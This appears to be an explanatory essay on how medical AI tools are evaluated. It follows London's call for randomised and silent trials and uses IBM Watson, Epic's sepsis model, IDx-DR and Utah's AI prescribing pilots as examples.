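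Hospitals often treat a new AI system as quality improvement, the routine work of making a service run better, rather than as research. London thinks this is one reason why well-controlled studies are rare. The Kenyan clinics show why the distinction can matter. Before the randomised trial, a quality-improvement study of 40,000 visits in the same network had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A manager could reasonably have declared success on that evidence, but the trial measured whether patients recovered, and its result was much less clear. MASAI took years to count interval cancers, but the Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in under three months. That weakens the excuse that trials are always too slow, at least when the outcome shows within days.

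### Hype and misplaced trust

Buyers could demand better evidence, but they need to know what to ask for. London uses the term "knowledge ecosystem" for what the medical profession collectively understands about a technology's abilities and limits. When it is healthy, enough reliable knowledge circulates for a hospital manager to judge a salesman's claims without being a computer scientist. London thinks hype has spoiled this shared understanding of AI. Researchers as well as companies contribute to the hype. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) titled the first version of their paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, though they dropped "superhuman" from the title in *Science*.

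London's main example is IBM's Watson. Major medical centres invested millions in the system, which admirers had called the future of health care, but by 2022 IBM had sold the business off in parts. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which Watson's cancer advice matched doctors' decisions in 33 per cent of Danish cases and 12 per cent of Chinese stomach cancer cases. The disagreement may mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that both plans were reasonable where different drugs were available. Agreement rates don't measure whether patients would have lived longer under Watson's advice or their doctors', and hospitals were buying the system without knowing this.

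The sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic records, was already in wide use when outside researchers published an external validation in 2021. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. Staff who get so many alerts soon learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

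Even a model that works well when a hospital buys it may perform worse after a change in patients or practice, which is called dataset shift. London's example is a rise in alerts from AI sepsis monitoring during the pandemic. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does, so a model trained before the pandemic could easily confuse the two. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, but the rise meant that hospitals could no longer rely on the old test results. London concludes that hospitals have to keep checking a system for as long as they use it.

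Clinicians can also trust a system too little, and London warns that some reject a well-tested tool merely because it is an algorithm. The Kenyan trial offers some support for this. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. The experts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 195. They considered most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Distrust is only one possible reason, since a busy officer may not have had time to act.

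### Does AI make care more uneven?

London predicts that AI will spread unwarranted variation, largely because there are many rival tools and little testing of them. His reasoning is plausible, but he infers the increase in variation and doesn't measure it.

AI could also reduce variation in care if many clinics use the same good model. Brodeur and colleagues compared language models with 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before and after a test. The clinicians' answers varied much more than the models'. But models can be inconsistent too. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even consistent advice would reduce variation only if clinicians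 acted on it, which the Kenyan officers often did not. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how differently clinics treat similar patients before and after they adopt a tool.

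## What changes does London propose, and have any been made?

London ends his 2022 article with five recommendations for funders, health systems, clinicians, developers, journal editors and regulators. He wants them to first look for tasks that current AI can do and that would make care more effective, efficient or equitable. He suggests value-sensitive design, in which patients, clinicians and others with a stake in a tool weigh its technical features against clinical goals at several points during its development.

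The developers would then work out what data the task requires and check whether existing records are adequate. If they aren't, London wants funders to pay to collect new data, with standardised measurements taken at the right intervals. He mentions Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme that gathers datasets specifically for AI, but says only that it "might be a step in the right direction". He thinks it will help if its organisers collect data to answer particular questions about important health needs.

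Work like this takes years and several kinds of expertise, so London wants universities and funders to reward researchers who stay with one system and collaborate across disciplines. He also suggests teaching clinicians and managers what AI can and can't do, and sending computer scientists on clinical rotations to see how complicated medical decisions are.

He also wants a standard way to state how mature each AI system is. The stages would run from basic science and proof of concept to confirmatory tests in real clinics and monitoring after release. Developers would have to state the intended use, possible uses that nobody has validated, and the kind of external validation the system has had. A hospital manager could then see, for example, that a sepsis model had been tested only on old records. Finally, London wants a larger role for implementation science, the study of how to get methods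 that work into routine care. Its specialists would mediate between developers and clinical teams and follow each system over time.

These proposals are modest, considering how deep London thinks the problems go. He says what people should do, but not who would make them do it or what would happen to a company that ignored his proposals.

### Trials before a practice takes hold

London argues for randomised trials earlier in the article, though his five recommendations don't mention them by name. To test new ways of delivering care in hospitals, he favours pragmatic trials, which take place in ordinary clinics with ordinary patients. One design he suggests is cluster randomisation, which randomly assigns whole clinics or wards. Assigning patients individually could obscure a tool's effect, because a doctor who has used its advice for a month will still remember it when treating patients in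 the control group.

Cluster trials need more patients than ordinary trials because people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient there adds less information than a patient from another clinic. Statisticians multiply the size of an ordinary trial by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so a trial that would otherwise need 2,000 patients needs almost 6,000.

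London wants these trials to happen before a practice becomes an organisational habit. After that, the hospital has trained its staff to work with the tool, and its managers have a reason to defend buying it. Testing whether the tool helped would then mean taking it away from some clinics.

London's general answer to the concern that patients in the control clinics lose out is that experts must really disagree about which care is better. Research ethicists call this condition clinical equipoise. One doctor's confidence in a tool doesn't end the disagreement. The condition also limits the trials London can ask for. If experts agree, on good evidence, that a reminder to prescribe a proven drug helps patients, he can't ask a hospital to withhold the reminder for half of them.

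Hype makes equipoise harder to judge, because it could lead experts to agree about a tool that nobody has tested properly. London could reply that only agreement based on good evidence counts. But someone would then have to judge the evidence, and London thinks the medical profession is badly prepared to do that for AI.

Delay can harm patients too. If a tool catches more cases of sepsis, patients in the control clinics miss that benefit during the trial. London doesn't address this problem directly in the article, but a stepped-wedge trial would partly solve it. Every clinic eventually gets the tool, in random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have it with clinics still waiting. If the hospital could only have installed the tool in stages anyway, the trial doesn't delay anyone's care. But a supplier of electronic records can often switch on a new feature everywhere at once,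 and in that case the trial makes some patients wait longer for a tool that may help them.

### The intervention ensemble

In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), London and three colleagues set out in more detail what a hospital needs to know about an AI tool. They borrow an idea from drug research. The same drug can help, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, the timing and the patient. Researchers therefore work out the conditions under which a drug is useful and test the drug and those conditions together, as a package the team calls an intervention ensemble. For AI, the ensemble consists of the tool and the knowledge, practices and procedures needed for it to benefit patients.

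One of their examples shows why the conditions matter. A model for detecting lung problems did much better on patients who already had a chest tube, a treatment for such problems. It would be less accurate before treatment, when a diagnosis is more likely to help.

The ensemble has six elements. McCradden and colleagues illustrate them with IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

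| Element | What developers should specify | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Whom the tool is for and how it should help | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, so that they get treatment sooner |
| Task and outcome | What the tool does and how staff use the result | Detects disease that is more than mild; staff refer these patients to a specialist and screen the others again later |
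| Performance threshold | How good the tool must be, given the alternatives | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5% |
| Performance across groups | Whether it works for everyone who will depend on it | No significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex |
| Use parameters and limits | Where and how it works | Standard camera, primary care, operators with four hours of training |
| Monitoring | How to notice if it gets worse | The algorithm is fixed; the team found no published plan for continuing safety checks |

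In the study that led to its approval, conducted at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). Eye specialists had reached a sensitivity of 33 to 73 per cent under similar conditions.

A clinic still can't tell from these figures how useful the referrals will be. About 24 per cent of the patients in the study had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would catch 209 of the 240 who had it and wrongly flag 76 of the other 760, so about a quarter of the referrals would be unnecessary. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where only 5 per cent had the disease, software with the same accuracy would catch about 44 of the 50 who had it and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so more than two-thirds of the referrals would be unnecessary.

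The approval study compared the software's results with experts' judgement. It did not test whether patients reached a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight, so McCradden and colleagues treat these benefits as hypotheses. The hypotheses are plausible because early treatment works.

A randomised trial called ACCESS has since tested one step in this chain. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. The trial randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, at an American children's diabetes centre to either an AI eye exam during their visit or a referral to an eye specialist with education about eye care. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group. The software gave abnormal results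 for 25 people, 16 of whom went on to see a specialist.

The perfect completion rate is probably due more to having the exam in the clinic than to the algorithm. If a doctor elsewhere had read photographs taken in the clinic, just as many patients might have completed the exam, though they would have waited longer for results. The trial is therefore better evidence for the whole arrangement than for the software. It measured completed exams, not eyesight. Nine of the 25 people with abnormal results did not complete the follow-up, and a more accurate algorithm would not have changed that.

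In the 2023 framework, McCradden and colleagues argue that AI should meet standards "symmetrical" with those for other medical interventions, which answers the possible objection that London holds AI to a higher standard than ordinary care. They don't require an explanation of how a model reaches its results, because doctors already use treatments that work by unknown mechanisms. This answer is convincing when AI is compared with drugs, but less so for software that changes staff rotas or appointments, because hospitals often change these without a trial. London could reply that the duty to learn covers those changes too, which would be consistent but would commit him to reforming much more than AI.

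### Silent trials

A silent trial runs a tool on live patient data while withholding its outputs from the people giving care. It is safer than a randomised trial and usually comes earlier. *AI as an intervention* recommends it as a way to see how well a model performs in conditions that differ from its training data before anyone pays for a randomised trial. In *CANAIRI*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced an international consortium that is developing guidance on silent trials. They explain that, besides testing accuracy, a hospital can use such a trial to choose the score at which a patient counts as high-risk, see whether the tool fits its staff's work, and check whether it is fair to its own patients.

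The consortium has found little agreement on how to run these trials. The preprint of *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met the reviewers' criteria. The great majority reported technical measures of performance. Far fewer described checking the tool's outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness. Researchers also paid less attention to the people who would use the tool.

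The final version appeared in *Nature Health*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported in February 2026 that there were still no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI. So far, the project has identified the problems and produced a plan for reform.

Even a good silent trial can't show that a tool helps, because nobody acts on the tool's outputs. Such a trial wouldn't have revealed that Kenyan clinical officers would often ignore sound advice. It is also ethically awkward, because doctors aren't told when the model correctly predicts that a patient is about to get much worse. The patient gets the same care as before the hospital had the tool, but withholding the warnings becomes harder to defend as more of them prove correct. A hospital could deal with this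 by deciding in advance how much evidence would end the trial.

### Who can afford to test?

Compulsory silent trials would be hardest on small hospitals. According to *The silent trial*, to run one a hospital needs enough patients to gather data in a reasonable time, people with AI expertise, somewhere to store the data, and a clinician who can secure funding. If small hospitals had to do without AI because they couldn't test it, the rule could widen the gaps in care that London wants to close.

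Large hospitals struggle as well. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The article, by Angus, Khera and many colleagues, including London, reports on a summit on AI held by the medical journal *JAMA*. Published in October 2025, it asks for progress in four areas: cooperation among everyone involved throughout a tool's life, better methods of evaluation, shared data, and incentives to do all this.

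The proposal for shared data comes closest to addressing the problem for small hospitals. Angus and colleagues propose a nationally representative network in which each health system keeps its own records but takes part in joint studies. A small hospital could then learn from places with similar patients. It would still need to check the tool locally, because performance depends on the staff and setting, but this check could be much simpler than a full evaluation. The network would need federal support, and Angus and colleagues expect financial, contractual and practical difficulties.

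In the report, Angus and colleagues also concede a good deal to critics who think trials are too slow, writing that relying on randomised trials by default, at least as researchers now run them, "seems quite impractical". Developers produce tools too quickly, and one tool might need several trials to cover all its uses. This position is more cautious than London's in 2022, although he was already recommending pragmatic designs. Angus and colleagues still support randomisation, and suggest platform trials, which keep one structure running while researchers add and drop treatments, and trials inside electronic records. They also point to the rapid A/B tests that other industries use, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product.

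A platform trial could help with models that change every few months, because researchers could add each new version without starting again. London could also use the intervention ensemble to argue that a silent trial may be enough to show that a new version is no worse, if it does the same task and clinicians use it in the same way. If the new version changes what clinicians do, the old trial no longer covers it. But fast methods work best for results that appear quickly. Measuring deaths over a year takes a year under any trial design, so for slow diseases researchers will have to rely on earlier signs or accept that their evidence concerns an older model.

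Other reforms have progressed faster but require less. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, is working with an industry coalition on a certificate for the responsible use of AI. Several proposed formats would describe a tool's design, intended use and performance, much as London recommended. Angus and colleagues find little evidence on how well such schemes work. They also observe that the proposed monitoring standards cover safety and correct procedure, but that none explains how to determine whether patients do better.

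### Paying for better evidence

Critics can also argue that London asks for too little. He blames billing for much of what is wrong with medical data, but his five recommendations mostly don't address payment and insurance. If a hospital earns more from a detailed billing code than from a careful measurement, training its managers in AI won't change that. London says in his conclusion that health systems themselves need reshaping, but he doesn't say how to pay for it.

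In the *JAMA* report, Angus and colleagues go further. They want laws, regulation and market rules that give hospitals and developers a reason to evaluate the AI tools they use. They note that insurers pay nothing for the use of most of these tools and only part of the cost of the rest. As a precedent, they cite a federal programme that spent $35 billion to encourage the use of electronic records, which more than 97 per cent of health systems adopted within a decade.

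The programme shows that money can change hospitals quickly, but it also helped spread the records that London criticises. Money for AI could likewise buy more software without better evidence, unless it came with conditions. For instance, an insurer could at first pay for a promising tool only if it was being tested in a trial, then make later payment depend on the result. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, already covers some treatments only if researchers collect evidence about them. London doesn't propose this for AI in his article, but it would fit his argument well and give companies a reason to finish their trials.

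### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying another way to gather evidence. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that an AI system from Nolla Health could write initial prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved skin treatments. It is for adults only and does not cover severe acne or prescribe pills.

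Review by doctors loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a clinical tool must normally reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before its supervision loosens, so that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". The pilot ends in October 2027.

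Much of the pilot fits the intervention ensemble, because it has a narrow use, clear limits and continuing checks. Like the eye screening that London approves of, it aims to speed up access to proven treatments. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is useful evidence for mild acne and familiar creams, because a mistake with them will seldom do lasting harm.

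The early stages include too few patients to show much about rare mistakes. If doctors found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Utah has tightened the rules of an earlier pilot for a similar reason. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes how the company Doctronic got permission for its AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. At first, the whole pilot could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, since success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well.

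Utah's permission is weaker than a regulator's approval of a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months without endorsing the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review first. The Utah office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

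London's standard would also require evidence of whether patients get better and how many would otherwise have gone without treatment. As with IBM's Watson, agreement with clinicians doesn't show either. The first stage is limited to 100 patients, so if more apply, Utah could find out inexpensively by choosing among them by lottery and comparing the skin of those accepted with the skin of those still waiting.
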